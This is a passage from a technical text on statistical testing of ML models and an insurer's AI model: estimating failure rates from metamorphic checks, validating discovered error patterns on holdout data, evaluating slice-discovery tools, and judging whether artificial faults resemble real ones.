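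Another remedy is to generate artificial violations. This is mainly useful when testers train a neural network to rank suspects, because a network that sees 90 satisfied groups for each violated one can learn to predict "satisfied" nearly every time. The extra violations can come from a *generative adversarial network*, which consists of one network that produces imitations and another that tries to distinguish them from real data. Here the imitations are new rows of the spectrum, each listing which statements supposedly ran in a violated group. When researchers tried this on conventional programs with several planted faults, the faulty statements generally moved up the ranking.

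But nobody ran the program to produce those rows, so they contain no new observations of it. If 5 of the insurer's 20 violations were false alarms from one bad paraphrase, and the generator kept that proportion, about 450 of 1,800 artificial violations would be copies of false alarms. The generator might also produce combinations of statements that could never run together. Testers should read the real violations before imitating them, and should base any estimate of chance on the 20 real groups, not the 1,800 artificial ones.

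Looking for more real violations is safer. If failures form regions, new questions that resemble the 20 violated ones should produce violations at a higher rate than random questions. The insurer can use the new groups, both violated and satisfied, to compare suspects within that region. It should leave them out when estimating how often the assistant fails for customers, because it chose them for being likely to fail.

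### When a check works better in some regions than in others

A low violation rate can mean that the model does well in a region or that the check misses its mistakes there. Suppose a fraction p of the groups in a region contain a wrong answer. The check catches a fraction d of these, and raises a false alarm in a fraction f of the groups where every answer is right. The violation rate that testers observe is

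observed rate = d × p + f × (1 − p)

Take two regions in which the false-alarm rate is 2 percent:

| Region | True failure rate (p) | Share caught (d) | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 9.8% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 5.6% |

Region B has twice as many failures but looks much better. More tests would not help, because they would only measure the 9.8 and 5.6 percent more precisely.

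Differences like this are realistic, as the tests by Cho and colleagues showed for different language tasks.

A check can miss a failure that happens only in some places, as the geocoders show. Rural addresses in Puerto Rico often refer to a marker on the highway, so a geocoder may return the point where a private road begins instead of the house. Padilla found 584 such results across the three services, between 100 metres and 2 kilometres from the right place. A check that reports a violation only above 2 kilometres misses all of them, so it makes rural results look better than they are. A lower threshold would catch more, but would probably also flag some harmless differences. In sparse rural areas, one service sometimes returned a neighbouring property less than 100 metres away, an error that the round trip can't reliably distinguish from ordinary imprecision.

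The round trip also gives no result when the geocoder finds no address to convert back. Google's service found a street address for 66 percent of the urban coordinates but only 46 percent of the rural ones. Its rural violation rate therefore covers fewer than half of the rural coordinates, and probably the easier ones. Testers should report the share of inputs they could check in each region alongside the violation rate.

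If testers know d and f, they can work backwards to the true failure rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (d − f)

For region A, this is (0.098 − 0.02)/(0.8 − 0.02), or 10 percent. For region B, it is (0.056 − 0.02)/(0.2 − 0.02), or 20 percent. Testers need a separate d for each region. If they used region A's 0.8 for both, they would estimate region B's failure rate at 4.6 percent, less than a quarter of the true figure.

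To estimate d and f, someone has to find out which answers in a sample from each region are wrong. Suppose an expert on the insurer's policies reads 200 random groups from region B and finds a wrong answer in 40 of them. If the check caught 8 of the 40, d is 8/40, or 0.2. If it also reported violations in 3 of the other 160 groups, f is 3/160, or about 0.02.

This sample gives a direct estimate of the failure rate, 40 out of 200, without the formula. The formula becomes useful later, when the insurer has thousands of new questions but no new labels and can combine the new violation rate with the old d and f. This assumes that the check still works equally well, which may stop being true if customers ask different questions or the insurer changes the model. A new model that makes its mistakes more consistently would lower d, so the violation rate could fall while the failure rate stayed the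 same.

A small sample also leaves much uncertainty, especially where the check is weak. With 8 of 40 failures caught, the true d could plausibly be between 0.10 and 0.35. Region B's failure rate could then be between 11 and about 42 percent, even if the testers knew the observed rate and f exactly. In region A, the same number of labels would give 16 of 20 failures caught and a range of about 9 to 14 percent. Region B's range is so wide because d is close to f, so the formula divides by a small number. If d and f were equal, the check would report violations equally often for right and wrong answers, and no correction could recover the failure rate.

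When the check is this weak, the insurer would do better to label new samples from the violated and satisfied groups separately. In region B, 5.6 percent of groups are violated, and about 71 percent of those contain a wrong answer. Of the 94.4 percent that are satisfied, about 17 percent do. Weighting the two gives

0.056 × 0.71 + 0.944 × 0.17 = 0.20

This avoids dividing by a small number and lets testers put most of their labels where they are most uncertain. In region B, they are most uncertain about the satisfied groups, which contain four-fifths of the failures.

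## How often a reported location is real and useful

Suppose a search finds that the insurer's assistant often contradicts itself about flooding under policies sold before 2015. Before spending a month on repairs, the engineers should check whether the pattern also appears in questions the search never used. A method can pass one test and fail another, so they would also like to know how well it finds problems that researchers have planted, and whether people who read its reports draw correct conclusions.

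### Checking a pattern on new data

Anyone who searches many attributes for patterns will find some by chance, and will overestimate their strength by using the same data to choose and measure them. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents a procedure, JANUS, for deciding which patterns to report.

JANUS requires a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether the input is long, which the auditors must settle before looking at the errors. They split the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, JANUS calculates the *lift* on the discovery set:

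lift = error rate with the property − error rate without it

JANUS creates *decoys* to measure how large a lift can arise by chance. It shuffles a property's yes and no labels among the examples while leaving the errors in place, so any lift that remains is a coincidence. For example, if 30 of 80 inputs were long, 30 random inputs now count as long.

JANUS then looks for a threshold that few decoys reach. Suppose there are L properties and K decoys, and that R properties and D decoys have a lift of at least a certain size in either direction. The estimated share of false findings among the R properties is

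(L / K) × D / R

JANUS chooses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is 10 percent or less. Suppose the insurer tests 40 attributes against 400 decoys. At a threshold of 10 percentage points, 8 attributes and 15 decoys qualify. There are 10 decoys per attribute, so chance alone should produce about 1.5 qualifying attributes, or about 19 percent of the 8. At 12 points, 5 attributes and 4 decoys qualify, and the estimate falls to 0.4/5, or 8 percent. Those 5 attributes go on to the holdout set.

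There, JANUS recalculates each lift. It confirms a property only if the lift has the same direction as before and is at least 10 points, and both groups contain enough examples.

Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions with a known difficulty. Each question asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to find a renewal code in a document full of tables. In half of the questions, one table linked a project directly to its code. In the other half, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. The model got 58 questions wrong, sometimes by returning the vendor instead of the code. JANUS tested ten properties and confirmed six:

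| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | 65% | 7.5% |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusingly similar rows | 70% | 31.4% |
| Long chain, confusingly similar rows | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Long chain, tables flattened into running text | 57.5% | 29.2% |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | 22.5% | 50% |

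Five of the six involve the long chain, so Repantis and colleagues count them as one pattern. The fifth row combines long chains with flattened tables. The model got 23 of those 40 questions wrong, compared with 29 of the 40 long-chain questions with ordinary tables. Flattening therefore went with fewer errors among long chains, yet the combination passed every check as a high-error group. Testers should compare a combination with the broader groups that contain it before reporting it.

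The researchers then ran JANUS on two public benchmarks where nobody knew the true patterns. On 150 questions from MuSiQue, which require facts from several paragraphs, the model made 66 errors. On 115 of the shorter questions from LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents, it made 59. JANUS tested 7 properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, and none reached the holdout stage.

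SliceLine found groups with error rates of 55 to 57 percent on MuSiQue, against 44 percent overall, and 85 to 93 percent on LongBench v2, against 51 percent overall. JANUS's results don't refute these findings, because JANUS tested only single properties on these benchmarks, while SliceLine searched combinations of them.

Another analysis of LongBench v2 shows how misleading a search can be. In the discovery set, 20 of 34 properties had a lift of at least 10 points. One of the largest was for texts dense with entity phrases, such as names, which had an error rate 36 points lower. A shuffle would produce a lift that large less than 1 percent of the time, which would be convincing if only this property had been tested. In the holdout set, the difference was 5 points.

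### Missed patterns and false reports

The empty results from the benchmarks are weak evidence that the model had no systematic weaknesses there. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property raised the error rate from a base of 40 percent. They also measured false reports by shuffling the errors in the real audits 50,000 times, so that any pattern JANUS confirmed had to be a coincidence.

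For comparison, they used the *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses. A property's p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the property were unrelated to the errors. The procedure ranks the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank r at which the p-value is at most 0.10 × r/L, and selects every property up to that rank. With 41 properties, if only one is selected, its p-value must be at most about 0.002. Both methods used the same holdout check.

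| | Table questions | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties tested | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| False report, JANUS | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| False report, Benjamini–Hochberg | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| JANUS confirms a true gap of 10 points | 3.3% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| True gap that JANUS confirms about 80% of the time | 36–37 points | 36–37 points | 46–47 points |

In audits of this size, JANUS reliably finds only very large differences, such as between error rates of 40 and 77 percent. For LongBench v2, it was more likely to report a pattern when none existed than to confirm a real gap of 10 points. These two probabilities come from different simulations, but they suggest that a single confirmed pattern from such a small audit deserves little trust.

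The high false-report rate for LongBench v2 comes from using too few decoys. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a property can qualify alone only if it beats every decoy. If no property matters, all 141 lifts are due to chance, and the largest belongs to a real property about 29 percent of the time (41/141). In the experiment, JANUS selected at least one property 23 percent of the time, before the holdout check removed most of these selections. Using 1,000 decoys lowered the false-report rate after the holdout check from 8.4 to 3.7 percent.

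Benjamini–Hochberg selected the same six properties in the table questions and none in the benchmarks. It needs no decoys and produced fewer false reports, so it seems the better default, although the simulations did not measure how many real patterns it misses.

A larger sample makes a true gap more likely to pass the holdout check only if the gap is above the required minimum. If the minimum is 10 points, a true gap of exactly 10 points passes about half the time at any sample size, and a gap of 7 points almost never passes when the sample is large enough. That minimum is too high for an insurer whose average violation rate is 5 percent, because a group with a rate of 12 percent would be well worth repairing. The insurer should set a lower minimum before it looks at the holdout results.

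Repantis and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of holdout examples needed to pass the check 80 percent of the time:

n ≈ 0.71 / (δ − c)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π) ]

Here p₁ and p₀ are the true rates inside and outside the group, δ is the difference between them, c is the required minimum and π is the group's share of the examples. Suppose the violation rate is 20 percent in a group that makes up a twentieth of all questions, and 5 percent elsewhere. If c is 10 percentage points, the insurer needs about 920 new metamorphic groups. It needs about 120 if it collects enough questions that fit the group's description to make up half of the new data.

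### What the check confirms when there are no right answers

Repantis and colleagues scored the model's answers against reference answers in all these audits. The insurer could do the same calculations with a violation flag instead, but a confirmed pattern would then mean only that violations are concentrated in a group. That group may not have more wrong answers than others, because consistent mistakes cause no violations.

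New data doesn't remove false alarms either, because a paraphrasing tool that drops the word "not" will do so in the holdout set too.

Testers should also split the data by source question rather than by metamorphic group. If they derive five groups from one customer's question and put three in the discovery set and two in the holdout set, the holdout set partly repeats what they have already seen. For the same reason, a shuffle should move the results of all five groups together.

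### Recovering groups that researchers planted

A recurring pattern may still describe the problem poorly. Researchers can test descriptions when they know which group of inputs a model handles badly, usually because they caused the weakness themselves. The usual measure, *precision at 10*, is the share of a slice's top ten inputs that belong to the known group. Researchers match each known group with the reported slice that scores highest for it.

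This matching favours methods that report many slices. Suppose the known group makes up a tenth of the data. A random set of ten inputs will usually contain about one member. But if a method reported 1,000 such sets, there would be an 80 percent chance that at least one contained five or more members and so scored 0.5 or higher. The owner of a deployed model can't pick out the best match, because that requires already knowing which inputs belong to the group.

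Domino's benchmark made such comparisons possible on a large scale. Eyuboglu and colleagues noticed that a trained model with one planted weakness may have others that nobody planned, and that a method gets no credit for finding those. They therefore added settings with simulated predictions, in which the errors outside the planted slice were random. In these settings, Domino's average precision at 10 was 0.57 for photographs, 0.77 for medical images and 0.70 for recordings of brain activity.

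The CB-SLICE paper by Konforti and colleagues adds a second measure, the share of all inputs in the matched slice that belong to the known group. Suppose researchers plant a problem in 100 questions, and a method reports a slice of 200 questions that includes 60 of those 100, with nine of the 60 in its top ten. Precision at 10 is 0.9, but the share for the whole slice is 0.3.

Konforti and colleagues compared methods on four image datasets with known problem groups, such as land birds photographed over water and cats photographed outdoors. Each cell in the table gives precision at 10, followed by the share for the whole slice. A "concept model" is the type of model that CB-SLICE requires.

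| Dataset | Domino, ordinary model | Domino, concept model | CB-SLICE, concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.53 / 0.05 | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| Faces | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.44 / 0.14 | 0.41 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

For birds, about half of Domino's top ten examples on the ordinary model came from the known groups, compared with 5 percent of the whole slice. Someone who read the top ten might well guess the problem, but they would learn almost nothing about it from the error rate over the whole slice. Testers should therefore write a description from the top examples, collect inputs that fit it and calculate the error rate on those inputs.

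Part of CB-SLICE's lead comes from searching only the model's errors. The known groups are more common among errors than in the full data, so even a random selection of errors would contain more of their members. K-means, a standard clustering method that does not take errors into account, had a precision at 10 of only 0.05 to 0.20 on the ordinary models.

Neither measure counts how much of the known group a method missed. In the example with 100 planted questions, the slice misses 40, but a slice of ten planted questions and nothing else would score perfectly on both measures. Konforti and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a known group may contain several distinct problems, which small, pure slices can separate. That is reasonable for diagnosis, but an insurer estimating how many customers a problem affects needs the missing questions too.

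### What people conclude from a slice

Someone has to interpret the slices. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people do this correctly. They trained a model to detect objects in photographs and used Domino and a similar tool, PlaneSpot, to find slices where it missed objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli. As a baseline, they made slices from randomly chosen model errors.

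The participants were 15 students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices of 20 images, without knowing which method had produced them, and for each slice described a group of images on which the model did badly. The researchers then looked for images that fitted each description, whether or not the model had got them right. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

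| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino was significantly better than random errors, but PlaneSpot's advantage could have been due to chance. The two tools' slices were about equally easy to describe, but the descriptions based on Domino's slices were correct much more often. The study is small, and the descriptions were not independent because each participant wrote 12. The researchers also checked the descriptions against images from the same test set that the tools had searched, so the study shows whether a description was true of that set, not whether the pattern would recur.

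Most importantly, descriptions were no more likely to be correct for *coherent* slices, in which most images fit one description. The number of fitting images had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60 percent of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61 percent for all slices from the two tools. Yet a coherent slice could easily lead participants to assume that the model did badly on everything that fitted the description.

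Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools cause this problem by selecting errors. Suppose the insurer tests 400 questions about theft and 20 cause violations, which is the average rate of 5 percent. A tool that looks for similar violations might present those 20 as a slice. The slice is coherent because all 20 are about theft, and a reader who isn't shown the 380 questions that caused no violations would wrongly conclude that the assistant has a problem with theft.

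People also disagreed about what a slice showed. Three participants described each slice, and all three described the same group for only a quarter of the slices from the two tools. For 30 percent of the slices, they gave three different descriptions. A team could therefore ask several people to describe a slice separately and then test each description.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool for that kind of test. Given a description, it searches for *all* the matching examples, including those the model got right. The paper treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses to be checked on the complete slice.

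Researchers have asked easier questions in later studies with people. In *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners compared the tool with its predecessor and chose the one they preferred. They judged how useful the slices seemed, but nobody checked whether the practitioners' conclusions about the model were right.

De Vita and colleagues recruited more people to evaluate TOPOMAP, collecting 20 responses to each of four questionnaires. Participants saw 15 example images from each of two clusters, then sorted new images into those clusters. For handwritten digits, they tended to succeed on the same pairs of clusters as the neural network that TOPOMAP uses to judge its maps (a correlation of 0.74). For small photographs, the correlation was only 0.35 and not quite statistically significant. The study shows that people can recognise some of the clusters, but participants did not have to find or explain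 a failure, so it can't show whether the map would help an engineer do so.

### Artificial faults in conventional software

Research on ranking program statements has a similar problem with planted causes. Most studies compared formulas on faults that a tool or a researcher had inserted, because thousands are easy to make and their locations are known. In *Evaluating and improving fault localization* (2017), Pearson, Campos and colleagues tested whether the formulas that performed best on inserted faults also perform best on real programmer mistakes.

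The researchers compared seven fault-localization techniques on 310 real faults from open-source Java programs and 2,995 artificial ones. To keep the comparison fair, they inserted the artificial faults into the same statements that programmers had changed to fix the real ones. They measured performance with the *EXAM score*, which is the position of the faulty statement in the technique's ranking divided by the number of statements, so a lower score is better.

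| Technique | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Op2 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| D* | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| Ochiai | 0.051 | 0.041 |
| Barinel | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| Tarantula | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| MUSE | 0.078 | 0.206 |

Metallaxis was the best technique on artificial faults and the second worst on real ones. Pearson and colleagues also checked ten claims from earlier papers that one technique was better than another. On artificial faults, seven held up, though the differences were small. On real faults, four were reversed and the other six showed no significant difference.

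Besides recording which statements ran, Metallaxis and MUSE make small changes to the program, one at a time, and look for changes that affect the failing tests. This gives them an unfair advantage on artificial faults. If a tool creates a fault by turning a + b into a − b, one of the changes Metallaxis and MUSE try will turn it back, and every failing test will pass. Almost no real fault can be undone by one such change. About three-quarters of real fixes involve several statements, and 30 percent add missing code, in which case no existing statement is wrong.

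The other five techniques, which use only spectra, did slightly better on real faults than on artificial ones, so the study is not evidence that spectrum-based ranking fails on real faults. It does show that small differences between formulas on artificial faults are a poor reason to choose one. The formula explained very little of the variation in these techniques' scores, and most of the variation came from differences between the faults. Even the best average leaves many statements to check, because a score of 0.04 in a program with 10,000 statements puts the fault in 400th place.

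### Seeded faults in neural networks

Studies of neural networks depend even more on artificial faults. De Vita and colleagues tested their maps on faults seeded by DeepCrime, a tool that makes changes such as corrupting some training labels or choosing a poor learning rate, then retrains the network. Kim and colleagues also used DeepCrime for their planted faults, because its changes are based on an analysis of developers' real mistakes. But a realistic type of mistake doesn't guarantee realistic failures. All five tools that Kim and colleagues compared had lower recall on the real faults than on the full set of faults.

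Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, directly measured how closely artificial faults resemble real ones, using 86 bugs from public collections. They seeded the corrected version of each program with artificial faults and compared the inputs that exposed these faults with the inputs that exposed the original bug. Because training involves chance, they trained each version five times and worked with probabilities. In a simplified example using counts, an artificial fault might make the network fail on 100 inputs and the real bug on 200, with 60 inputs in both sets.

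*Coupling strength* = 60/100 = 0.60

*Overlap* = 60/(100 + 200 − 60) = 0.25

These are about the best typical results in the study. For most of DeepCrime's types of change, median coupling was between 0.5 and 0.6, and median overlap was between 0.15 and 0.25. A second tool, which alters a network after training, scored significantly lower on both measures, but it takes much less compute because it doesn't retrain the network.

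The coupling figures are hard to interpret alone. If a bug makes a network fail on half of all inputs, an unrelated artificial fault will have a coupling strength of about 0.5 by chance. The low overlap matters more for finding failure regions, because it means that an artificial fault and a real one mostly affect different inputs. A map that groups failures from artificial faults into a few clusters might not do the same for real bugs. However, the artificial faults were not designed to imitate each bug, so complete overlap would not be expected.

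The "real" faults in such studies are also doubtful. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues traced 305 faults from five benchmarks back to their sources, mostly questions on Stack Overflow. They checked whether the faulty code, the fix and the training data matched the source, and whether the data was realistic. Only 47 faults (15 percent) met all these conditions. Some benchmark authors had reduced the training data in the faulty version and restored it in the fixed one, which adds a second fault that the original programmer never made. Jahangirova and colleagues tried to reproduce 90 of the more realistic faults, waiving the training data conditions for some, and succeeded with 49.

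Three of those five benchmarks supplied 67 of the 86 bugs Ahmed and colleagues used. Low overlap between artificial and "real" faults may therefore be partly due to changes the benchmark authors introduced.

Jahangirova and colleagues also found that DeepCrime could fully reproduce only 20 percent of the 305 faults. The figure rises to 43 percent without two benchmarks that contain faults or software DeepCrime was not designed for. Another reason it is low is that many real bugs combine several mistakes, as many as 13 in one case, whereas DeepCrime makes one change at a time.

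Seeded faults are still worth using, partly because real ones are scarce. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study that could reproduce only about 3 percent of the deep-learning faults reported on two public sites. Seeding also lets researchers control how large or rare a fault is and gives them a known answer to score against. A method that can't find a large seeded fault is unlikely to find a subtle real one, so these tests can at least rule out bad methods.

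In conventional software, there is also direct evidence in favour of using artificial faults. Ahmed and colleagues describe three studies that found a close relationship between detecting artificial faults and detecting real ones, including one at Google, where tests written to catch artificial faults also caught real bugs. This is compatible with the results of Pearson and colleagues, because artificial faults can show whether a set of tests is likely to detect that something is wrong, even if they are a poor guide to which technique will find the cause.

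The insurer can test the procedure better with problems its engineers have already found and fixed than with invented faults or public benchmarks. For example, it can put an outdated policy document back in the search index of a private copy of the assistant, run the whole procedure, and check whether the search component ranks first and whether an engineer who doesn't know about the change reaches the right conclusion.
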